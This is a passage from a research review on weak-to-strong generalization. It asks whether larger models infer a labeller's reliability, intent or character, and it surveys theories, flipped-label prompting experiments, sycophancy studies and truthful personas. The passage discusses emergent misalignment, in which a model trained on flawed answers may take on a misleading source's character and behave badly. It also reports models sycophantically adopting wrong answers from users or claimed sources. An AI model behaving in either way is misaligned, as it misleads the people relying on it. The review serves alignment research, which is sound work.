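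These results concern prompts, whereas weak-to-strong training changes a model's parameters. Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to training by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts this inference account with an accumulation account. In the accumulation account, training pushes on internal directions that help with the narrow task, and some of these also happen to control unrelated behaviour. If that account is right, the calculation below does not describe what models do.

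### How better error detection changes the conclusion

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the Bayesian picture would imply for model size. Suppose a reader receives labels from an unknown source that is either fallible, and wrong 20% of the time, or misleading, and wrong 90% of the time. The reader starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the source is fallible.

The reader uses its own knowledge to judge whether each label is right. A knowledgeable reader, representing a large model, judges correctly 95% of the time. A less knowledgeable one, representing a small model, judges correctly 60% of the time. The knowledgeable reader judges a label from the fallible source to be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, where the first term covers the errors it catches and the second covers the correct labels it misjudges. The table gives the equivalent figures for each case,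 and the factor by which each judgement multiplies the odds that the source is misleading.

| Reader's accuracy | Looks wrong, if source is fallible | Looks wrong, if source is misleading | Factor when a label looks wrong | Factor when a label looks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 86% | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 44% | 58% | 1.32 | 0.75 |

Now suppose every label is wrong. The 95% reader notices nearly all of the errors, so its odds grow by an average factor of about 3.2 per label, and it reaches even odds after about 4 labels. The 60% reader typically sees six of every ten labels as wrong and four as right, so its odds grow by a factor of only 1.32⁶ × 0.75⁴, or about 1.7, over those ten labels. It needs about 91 labels to reach even odds.

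If only 20% of the labels are wrong, both readers become more confident that the source is fallible, but the 95% reader does so much faster. Ten labels typically multiply the odds that the source is fallible by about 24,000 for the 95% reader and by about 1.5 for the 60% reader.

The weaker reader's conclusion changes when about 55% of the labels are wrong, and the better reader's changes at about 57%. These thresholds depend on the invented error rates, but the general pattern doesn't. A reader with better knowledge reaches a conclusion faster, and the share of wrong labels determines which conclusion it reaches.

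This suggests that size should help when few labels are wrong and hurt when most are. A large model that quickly infers that its source is honest but fallible can reasonably treat apparent errors as slips and rely on its own knowledge, but one that quickly infers that its source is misleading might start to behave badly. The two kinds of experiment fit this pattern. A supervisor that beats guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions is wrong less than half the time, while the datasets usually used to produce emergent misalignment consist of flawed answers.

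But the harmful half of the prediction holds only if the model also takes on the source's character. A model that concludes a source is misleading could instead reverse its labels on yes-or-no questions, since a source that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. The calculation shows how skill at spotting errors could help with both labeller modelling and character inference, but it gives no reason to think that a model with this skill is also inclined to imitate whoever made the errors.

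The label counts are also only illustrative. If evidence builds up more slowly than Bayes' rule implies, as Bigelow and colleagues found with prompts, both readers need more labels and the gap between their counts widens. For example, if evidence grew with the square root of the number of labels, the 95% reader would need about 16 labels and the 60% reader about 8,200.

### Incompetence or malice

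The calculation also leaves out a third kind of source, one that is wrong 90% of the time because it is incompetent. Every run of right and wrong labels is exactly as probable from this source as from the misleading one, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. The reader's odds between incompetence and malice therefore stay the same, no matter how many labels the reader sees or how well the reader spots errors.

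Such sources are plausible. A source that knows nothing would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions wrong, so being wrong 90% of the time would require a systematic misconception or an intention to mislead. But there are many ways to be wrong when writing code or giving medical advice, so an incompetent source could easily fail 90% of the time. An honest source could do badly even on simple questions if someone chose them because people commonly get them wrong, as in TruthfulQA.

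Only the pattern of errors, or information about the context, can be evidence of malice. Suppose that half of an incompetent adviser's mistakes are dangerous and half are overcautious, while 90% of a malicious adviser's mistakes are dangerous. Each dangerous mistake then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of incompetence, eight dangerous mistakes in a row would be enough to make malice the more likely explanation. One overcautious mistake would divide the odds of malice by five. A larger model might well be better at noticing this pattern, because telling which mistakes are dangerous takes medical knowledge.

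In weak-to-strong experiments, though, the pattern of errors suggests incompetence, because the supervisor fails on questions that are too hard for it. A student that was very good at reading such patterns should therefore conclude that its supervisor means well. Its success with weak labels would then be weak evidence about whether it is quick to suspect malice.

Inferences about character are ambiguous in the same way. Marks and colleagues treat insecure code as evidence against a competent, ethical assistant, but an assistant that writes it could lack either competence or ethics. If a model learned to be incompetent, it should get worse at everything without becoming malicious. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of a particular character changed behaviour across many contexts while preserving general capabilities. Learned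 incompetence is a poor explanation for that result, though the training data were designed to convey a character.

The conclusion also depends on how readily a model attributes malice. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet, then asked why he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

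Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings of possible motives in a related story about a doctor with readings from its internal representations. They found no sign that it attributed malice internally but left it out of its answers. The model was judging a character in a story, not the source of its training data, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning. If it does, models initially treat malice as very unlikely, and a high error rate alone won't lead them to infer bad intent instead of incompetence.

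## Explanations that need no inference about the labeller

A student can beat its supervisor for purely statistical reasons, as theorists have proved in several ways since 2024. Premise 2 of the argument is that larger students recover the truth from weak labels by inferring what the labels mean. The more of the gain the statistical explanations cover, the less evidence it provides about the student's ability to infer anything.

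### Averaging out the errors

Suppose the training data contains 11 nearly identical questions, and the supervisor labels each one independently with a 70% chance of being right. A student that cannot tell the questions apart has to give them all the same answer. The best fit is the average of the 11 labels, which falls on the side of the majority. The majority is right about 92% of the time, so the student reaches about 92% accuracy from labels that are 70% accurate, with no knowledge of the subject or the labeller.

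The vote doesn't help if the supervisor gives all 11 questions the same label, because the majority is then right only 70% of the time. Real cases probably fall between fully shared and independent errors. Suppose a misconception makes the supervisor get every question wrong in 20% of such groups, while in the other groups each label is independently right 87.5% of the time. The labels are still 70% accurate overall, but the majority is right in only about 80% of groups, and adding more labels to each group cannot raise that above 80%.

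Weak labels seem poorly suited to averaging out errors because, as *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out, a weak model that gets an input wrong once would get it wrong again. Averaging can help only if the supervisor's systematic errors look close to random to the student, so most of the theories are about when that happens.

### Errors the student cannot fit

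The best-known result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed representation, meaning a list of numbers that summarises each input. Fine-tuning then only chooses a simple function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum. Under certain assumptions, they prove that:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

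The student's error and the supervisor's error are each the average squared difference between their answers and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers after training and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

For example, suppose the right answer to each of three questions is 1, and the supervisor answers 1, 0.4 and 1. A student that must give the same answer to all three fits the supervisor's answers best with their average, 0.8. Measured by mean squared error, the supervisor's error is 0.12 and the misfit between student and supervisor is 0.08. The student's error is the difference, 0.04.

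The proof is geometric. Each possible function is a point, and the functions the student can represent form a flat surface. Training moves the student to the point on that surface nearest the supervisor. If the true function also lies on the surface, then the supervisor, the student and the true function form a triangle with a right angle at the student, and the result follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

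The basic theorem assumes squared loss, unlimited data, and a student that can represent the truth. It also assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with extra error terms, for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, and so to yes-or-no labels.

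In tests on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, the gain followed the misfit closely but not exactly. On one dataset, the student with the best supervisor had an error of 1.07, above the maximum of 0.90 given by the exact formula, so the assumptions did not fully hold.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor does not by itself show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues had an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one, the misfit between them measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The theorem predicts a gain only when the student can represent the truth but not its supervisor's errors. This may be why the larger student models in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments disagreed more with their supervisors without recovering more of the performance gap.

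### Correct labels on similar examples

Lang and colleagues give a different reason why a student might reject a wrong label. Suppose a wrongly labelled film review has many close paraphrases with correct labels. A student that gives similar texts the same answer would get the paraphrases wrong if it copied the error, so its training loss is lower if it contradicts the one bad label.

For a student that always answers neighbouring examples alike, their bound is:

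student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong. The expansion, c, measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If c is 0.8, any sizeable group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. A student that sometimes answers neighbours differently gets an extra error term.

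Low disagreement helps here, whereas in the misfit theorem high disagreement implies a larger gain. The two results are compatible because both describe a student that fits its labels as well as it can but cannot fit some of their errors.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. Among negative reviews that received a label, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, even in the worst of five training runs. With an expansion of about 0.85 and 12% disagreement, the formula gives a limit of about 9%, and a tighter version gives 5%. On positive reviews, the expansion was only about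 0.5, and the student was wrong slightly more often than the rule, 35% of the time against 33%.

The student also learned to classify reviews that contained neither word. Its error on these was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion and give the same explanation, that the unlabelled reviews have labelled neighbours.

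A rule that counts two words has no beliefs or aims for the student to infer, but the student still corrected some of the rule's errors. The student's representation made this possible. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly, including its errors, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

### Features the two models do and don't share

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a supervisor's systematic errors can look random to a student. Suppose two models have to identify the make of a car from a photograph. The supervisor relies on body shape, and the student on the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on body shape but are almost unrelated to the logo, so the student can average them out.

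Their theory uses the intrinsic dimension of each model, roughly the number of independent features it needs for the task. Let d_w be the supervisor's dimension, d_s the student's, d_shared the overlap between their features, and N the number of weak labels. Part of the supervisor's error comes from random noise in the data it trained on, and this part, the variance, is proportional to d_w. For the student, the corresponding quantity is:

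d_shared + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_shared)

The student inherits the supervisor's variance on the features they share, no matter how many weak labels it gets, but the variance from the supervisor's other features shrinks as the number of labels grows. Suppose the supervisor uses 200 features, the student uses 100, and there are 1,000 weak labels. If they share 10 features, the student's variance is 29, compared with 200 for the supervisor in the same units, and the theory guarantees a PGR of about 0.86, measured in squared error. If they share 90, the student's variance is 101 and the guaranteed PGR drops to about 0.5.

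These numbers depend on the assumption that both models can represent the task almost perfectly, so that noise causes nearly all of the supervisor's error. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in artificial tests, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. This limits how well the theory explains the language-model results, where supervisors also get some questions wrong because they are too hard.

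Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the opposite case, where the student has features that its supervisor lacks. The supervisor's labels carry little information about these features, so errors that involve them keep the student below its strong ceiling. The student therefore benefits when the supervisor's errors depend on features the student doesn't use, but falls short when the right answers depend on features the supervisor doesn't have.

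Their theory also covers benign overfitting, in which a student reproduces the wrong labels on its training examples but doesn't repeat those errors on new ones. This happens when the errors do not line up with the main features in the student's representation. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies an extreme case, in which the weak labels are barely better than random guesses. The student either succeeds or does no better than random guessing, depending on the conditions.

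### Stopping before the student learns the errors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student doesn't need the useful starting representation that all the accounts so far give it. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and training adjusts only the second. Neither is pretrained. The student's only advantage is its greater width, which gives it more random features to combine, but it can still beat its supervisor if training stops early enough.

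A student can become more accurate than its weak supervisor because a network learns some patterns faster than others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse an infinitely wide student. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the supervisor's answers, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern, so with unlimited training it would copy the supervisor. If ψ is 1 for a simple pattern and 0.01 for a complicated one, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second. When the truth is simple and the supervisor's errors are complicated, a student that stops training at that point has learned most of the truth and few of the errors.

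The student's error cannot be lower than about the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could fall to about 0.01, but if the supervisor's is 0.5, the student's could fall only to about 0.25. Oliveira and Paquette find that the student can remove error caused by the supervisor's particular set of random features, but can't recover what the supervisor was unable to represent. Their formulas are approximations that closely match simulations. They also show that when the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, no single stopping time suits all of them, and the gain can be smaller.

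In the ridge regression that Moniri and Hassani study, a penalty on large weights has a similar effect to early stopping, because it keeps the student from fitting its labels too closely. These results are consistent with the overfitting seen in language models trained on labels from much weaker supervisors.

### Combining different knowledge

Most of these theories treat the supervisor as a flawed source of something the student could already do. But a supervisor fine-tuned on correct labels may also know things the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether this contributes to the gain. It measures how similar two models are with:

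similarity = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they agree 84% of the time, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence.

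Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects that accuracy gap, though similarity still has some predictive value. The researchers note that they have not shown that dissimilarity causes the gain.

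They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling model got them right. When only the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often overrode its supervisor using what it already knew. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers could be luck, since two copies of the same model trained on different labels will disagree on some questions.

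The strong ceiling may therefore not be the upper limit on a student's accuracy. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the untrained students, 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the trained students and 86.3% for the ceiling models. A student that was right whenever either its supervisor or its ceiling model was right would have scored 89.2%.

A student could combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's this well without a model of the supervisor. It could rely on its own knowledge where it is confident and learn from the label where it is not.

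### Inferring the task from flawed examples

The theory closest to premise 2 is in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024). It builds on the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a model's answers are a weighted mixture over hidden concepts. In their setup, the supervisor has the right concept but makes errors in applying it, and the aim is to pass on the concept without the errors.

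In one experiment, the concept was talking like a pirate. Falcon 7B, a small model prompted to answer as a pirate, got the style right but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When the researchers put examples of such answers in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same question, it replied like a pirate and named Newman. In this method, which they call refinement, the stronger model rewrites the weak answers and then trains on its own versions.

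They prove that refinement works in a simplified setting. The error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks in proportion to e^(−ρn), where n is the number of weak examples in the prompt. For a supervisor that adds random noise:

ρ = 1 / (16(σ² + σ′²))

Here σ² is the noise in the strong model's own answers and σ′² is the noise the supervisor adds. If the two are equal, the model needs twice as many examples as it would with perfect ones. It still reaches the right concept while treating the examples as if they came from a competent source. So even in the theory most favourable to premise 2, the strong model can infer the concept without modelling its supervisor or detecting that it is weak.

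Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak answers did much worse in these experiments. It taught the pirate style but reduced the quality of the content, and it often made GPT-3.5 worse at mathematics. Refined answers improved GPT-3.5's mathematics but helped GPT-4o-mini only a little. Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalization should count only if the student beats both its supervisor and its own performance before training. By that standard, students that already know a task well have little to gain from weak labels.

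The theory assumes that the student already has the right concept, so it does not cover a student that lacks it. A later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), states the assumption explicitly: the original and desired models differ only in how often each concept occurs.

### What the theories imply about size

Few of these theories include model size directly. The table gives what each seems to imply for a larger student with the same supervisor.

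| Explanation | When a larger student should gain more | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | It groups similar questions together and doesn't memorise individual labels | Neither |
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | It represents the truth better but still can't fit the supervisor's errors | Neither |
| Similar examples (Lang and colleagues) | It answers similar questions more consistently | Neither |
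| Intrinsic dimension (Dong and colleagues) | It needs fewer features, or shares fewer with its supervisor | Neither |
| Missing features (Xue and colleagues) | Its extra features don't matter for the task; otherwise it falls further short of its ceiling | Neither |
| Early stopping (Medvedev and colleagues) | It is wider, and training stops in time | Neither |
| Different knowledge (*Great Models Think Alike*) | It knows more that its supervisor doesn't | Neither |
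| Latent concept (Somerstep and colleagues) | Its own answers are less noisy, so it identifies the concept from fewer examples | Concept inference |

"Neither" means that an explanation involves neither concept inference nor labeller modelling. None of the theories predicts that larger students always gain more, which fits the mixed results across language tasks, chess and preferences. The missing-features account fits chess especially well. A larger student may have more knowledge about positions that a small supervisor cannot teach, and so recover a smaller share of the gap.

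Parameter count also matters less in these theories than the quality of the representation. When Charikar and colleagues gave their two-layer and eight-layer networks very little pretraining data, the eight-layer network learned the worse representation and behaved like the weaker model. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions, which would favour larger students.

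Accounts this flexible can explain almost any size trend after the fact, so advance predictions are more convincing. Xue and colleagues used their theory to derive a measure that compares two models' representations without needing correct labels. It correlated strongly with weak-to-strong performance in experiments with 52 language models. This is better evidence for a statistical explanation than a proof about a simplified network, though the correlation doesn't rule out that models also infer the labeller's intent.

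### Whether this is inference under another name

A defender of premise 2 could reply that the statistical and inferential explanations describe the same process at different levels. A chess program's move results from arithmetic, but it can still be correct to say the program is defending its queen. Similarly, finding the function that best fits some labels could be how a student works out what the labels are about. Charikar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may "glean the essence" of a task from GPT-2's labels, and the proof they then give involves only distances between functions.

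*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents a theory in which pretraining gives the student features for many tasks, and training on weak labels strengthens the feature for one of them while leaving the others intact. This result describes how training changes a network's parameters, but one could just as naturally say that the student has identified the task.

The reply works for concept inference, but it makes premise 2 easier to satisfy and less useful to the argument. Ridge regression, for example, is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior that favours small weights. If that counts as inferring what the labels mean, so does almost any successful learning from noisy data. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum, which cannot infer bad intent, so inference in this broad sense gives no reason to expect larger models to interpret flawed data as malicious.

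The reply is less convincing for labeller modelling. None of these theories requires the student to represent what its supervisor believes, wants or tends to get wrong. They show only that a student can succeed without such a representation, and a large language model might still have and use one. To find out, researchers would need to keep the questions and labels the same, change only what they tell the student about their source, and see whether the student learns something different.

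## Whether models use cues about a source's reliability

A student can take its source's reliability into account only if something in the data reveals it. The data in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments reveals very little, because every label comes from the same supervisor and nothing marks its source. Other researchers have built data that includes such marks. Some train a model on this data, as in weak-to-strong experiments, and others put it in a prompt. Most work on recent models uses prompts, so it is less directly comparable.

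### Random tags as marks of reliability

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports the most careful training experiment. The researchers replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". A definition links an alias to a person and starts with a tag, a random six-character string that stands for a source. For example, in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the source "qwerty" identifies xyz as Cleopatra.

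1. In the first stage, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. One tag always came with true definitions, so if it linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The other tag always came with false ones. It might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK.
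2. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on new definitions only, with new aliases and the same two tags. Nothing in this data showed which definitions were true.
3. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers matched the new definitions better when those definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later data.

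They also varied how often each tag marked a true definition. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the tag affected the model more than whether a definition was true. The model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions better than the unreliable source's few true ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions.

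The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The researchers expected this, since a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the UK before it can detect that a definition is false. When they replaced the famous people with numbers from 0 to 99, which required no outside knowledge, a tiny language model trained from scratch showed a weak version of the effect. An image-recognition network with 29 million parameters also showed it, with patterns of pixels as the tags. The size trend therefore probably reflects how much a model knows rather than a special skill at judging sources.

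The mechanism may not involve any judgement of a source either. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, if a definition carried the reliable tag, training on it moved the parameters in a direction closer to the one produced by training on the matching answers. Learning such a definition therefore also shifted the answers. Simple classifiers could not predict which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal state while it answered questions, so the model probably did not recall the source and decide whether to trust it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation.

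When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. This fits poorly with the idea that the model trusts the reliable tag more, and the researchers could not explain it.

This experiment supports a very limited form of labeller modelling, one of the three kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise interprets the result as a model inferring a source's reliability from evidence elsewhere in its training data. The model learned which source's statements were useful, but nothing about what either source believed or wanted. It also had two sources to compare and correct answers to check them against, whereas a student trained on weak labels has one source and can check it only against what it learned in pretraining.

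### Warnings in the training data

A plain warning should be an easier cue than a random string. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents containing false facts, with clear signs added that the documents were false. One sign was a notice that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The signs weakened the models' resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregiously false.

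The models could easily pick out the disclaimer when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy. During training, they either did not use this ability or absorbed the false information despite it. Only an instruction to pretend that the information was true kept the training from implanting the belief.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained only on the definitions. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not", but the wording made no such difference on questions about that person's life, such as which country they lived in.

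This is a problem for any argument that assumes a large model will use what it can work out about a source when it learns from that source. A model may be able to explain why its training data is unreliable and still learn from the data as if it were sound.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

Prompts give almost the opposite result, with larger models responding more strongly to what the examples imply. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models 16 examples of each class in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They flipped a growing share of the labels, until every positive review was labelled negative and vice versa. They scored the models against the correct labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

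Small models hardly changed their answers when the example labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, and the largest version of Google's PaLM also fell well below chance. When the researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones, so they were better at learning a new rule from examples alone.

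Larger models do not always discount wrong labels, and the largest were not the hardest to mislead. A person who saw 32 reviews, each with the opposite of its correct label, would probably conclude that the task was to answer backwards. The larger models appear to have done the same, which is good concept inference even though it looks like failure when their answers are graded against the original labels. When most labels are right, as in weak-to-strong experiments, the same ability leads models toward the correct answers.

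These models are now old, and the trend looks less consistent in later work. Wei and colleagues themselves had to count the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a small model because it behaved like one. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families and again found that flipped labels sway larger models more. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters can learn flipped labels on tasks that depend more on understanding a passage than on outside knowledge, which counts against a strict size threshold.

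In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper reported an "override rate" of exactly zero and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more informative, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 lost when eight flipped examples replaced eight correct ones, on the five tasks with two possible answers.

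| Task | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 17.3 | 9.1 | 30.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 24.0 | 11.1 | 37.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 37.1 | 11.8 | 32.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 10.3 | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 16.2 | 13.2 | 5.8 |

The largest model lost the most on three tasks and the least on one, while the middle model usually lost the least. All three had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow written requests. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made PaLM models rely more on the ordinary meaning of labels, and the instruction-tuned PaLM models never fell below chance. Krishna Kumar's results partly agree. With flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 37% on SST-2, compared with 47% for the instruction-tuned version.

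### How a false example changes the answer

A model that follows false examples might no longer represent the right answer, or it might still represent it but output something else. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested this in *Overthinking the Truth* by estimating a model's answer partway through its computation. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and they applied the final decoding step to earlier layers to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there.

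In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. The two then diverged at a depth that, for a given model, was similar across almost all datasets. In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, switching off the layers after the sixteenth raised average accuracy with flipped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, but had little effect when the labels were correct. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the gain with flipped labels was only about one point.

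Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Some heads in the later layers attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their labels. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompting with correct and incorrect examples, averaged over 14 datasets, and hardly affected accuracy with correct examples. The researchers saw no sign that model size changed the overall pattern.

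They describe the problem as a model inferring the intent of a task and also learning the user's errors. But attention heads that copy labels from similar examples can reproduce a labeller's errors without representing the labeller, so the result is only weak evidence that models represent labellers. It does show that a model can give a false answer without having lost the true one.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found the same sequence in newer models. When all eight examples had the same label and the right answer was the other label, Llama 3.2 1B represented the right answer almost perfectly in its middle layers but never gave it. Liu reports that the effect is stronger in larger models, but nearly every model scored 0% in this condition. The effect looks stronger in Qwen3 8B mostly because that model scored higher when the examples included both labels.

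Liu also used nonsense labels, such as "vex" and "nit", and found that models put almost no probability on the sensible answer. Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian picture of in-context learning. That conclusion seems too strong, since eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next will be nonsense too.

### Stated reliability in newer models

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether models use reliability cues more directly, by telling them how accurate a source has been. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered multiple-choice questions that they normally got right, with an added claim in favour of a wrong option. The models chose that option more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They also followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more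 often than they followed the user.

This experiment changes the description of the source while keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed, so it is much closer to the test that weak-to-strong research lacks. It supports the idea that models model the labeller, but only when they are prompted.

Not every model responds this way. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Claude model followed wrong answers 2.6% of the time when the prompt described their source as 20% reliable, and 20.3% of the time at 90%. A Gemma model went from 1.3% to 58.6%. A GPT model barely changed, and Qwen3-32B followed about a quarter of the wrong answers whatever the stated reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models clearly prefer credible sources but can be swayed by repetition, and it offers a fine-tuning method to prevent this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that judging sources might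 be hard for models because pretraining mixes documents from every kind of source, usually without recording where they came from. A model therefore has to learn to tell sources apart mainly by their style.

Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. On a mix of questions that each model had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. A model that resists wrong labels may therefore be slow to change any answer, rather than especially good at judging which labels to trust. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) suggests that more capable models rely more on their own knowledge, based on a comparison in which the GPT-4o family did so most and the Llama family least. Those families differ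 in many ways besides capability, but the suggestion conflicts with the simple conclusion from the flipped-label work that larger models are easier to sway.

In two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, Shapira and colleagues also identified 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' false claims and set them to zero. The models then responded less to credible sources too, even when the source was right. But they could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before. Deciding how much to trust a claim and working out a task therefore seem to depend on at least partly different weights. This is a reason to doubt that "intent inference" is a single capacity.

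None of this tests whether a model can recognize bad intent. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) notes that vigilance toward a source involves judging both its competence and its benevolence, and a stated accuracy figure is relevant only to competence.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

Testing for character inference requires a different experiment, in which the model itself becomes more or less truthful. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that pretraining text comes from groups of writers, some generally truthful and others not, and that a model learns to represent each group as a persona.

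Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on answers to TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on 164 factually unrelated questions from the same set. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before training, 74% after training on true answers, and 10% after training on false ones. Training on ordinary trivia and search questions did not raise the share of truthful answers, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

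The evidence was more mixed on a separate set of common misconceptions. Human judges rated 54% of the model's answers truthful before training and 59% after training on true answers, a difference within the margin of error. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 31%.

To see where such a persona might come from, the researchers trained small networks on arithmetic equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The network then extended each agent's habits to an operator that agent had not used in the training data. In another version, no group of agents was consistently truthful across operators, and the network showed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful new agent, because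 the agent most similar to that one used the operator's false meaning.

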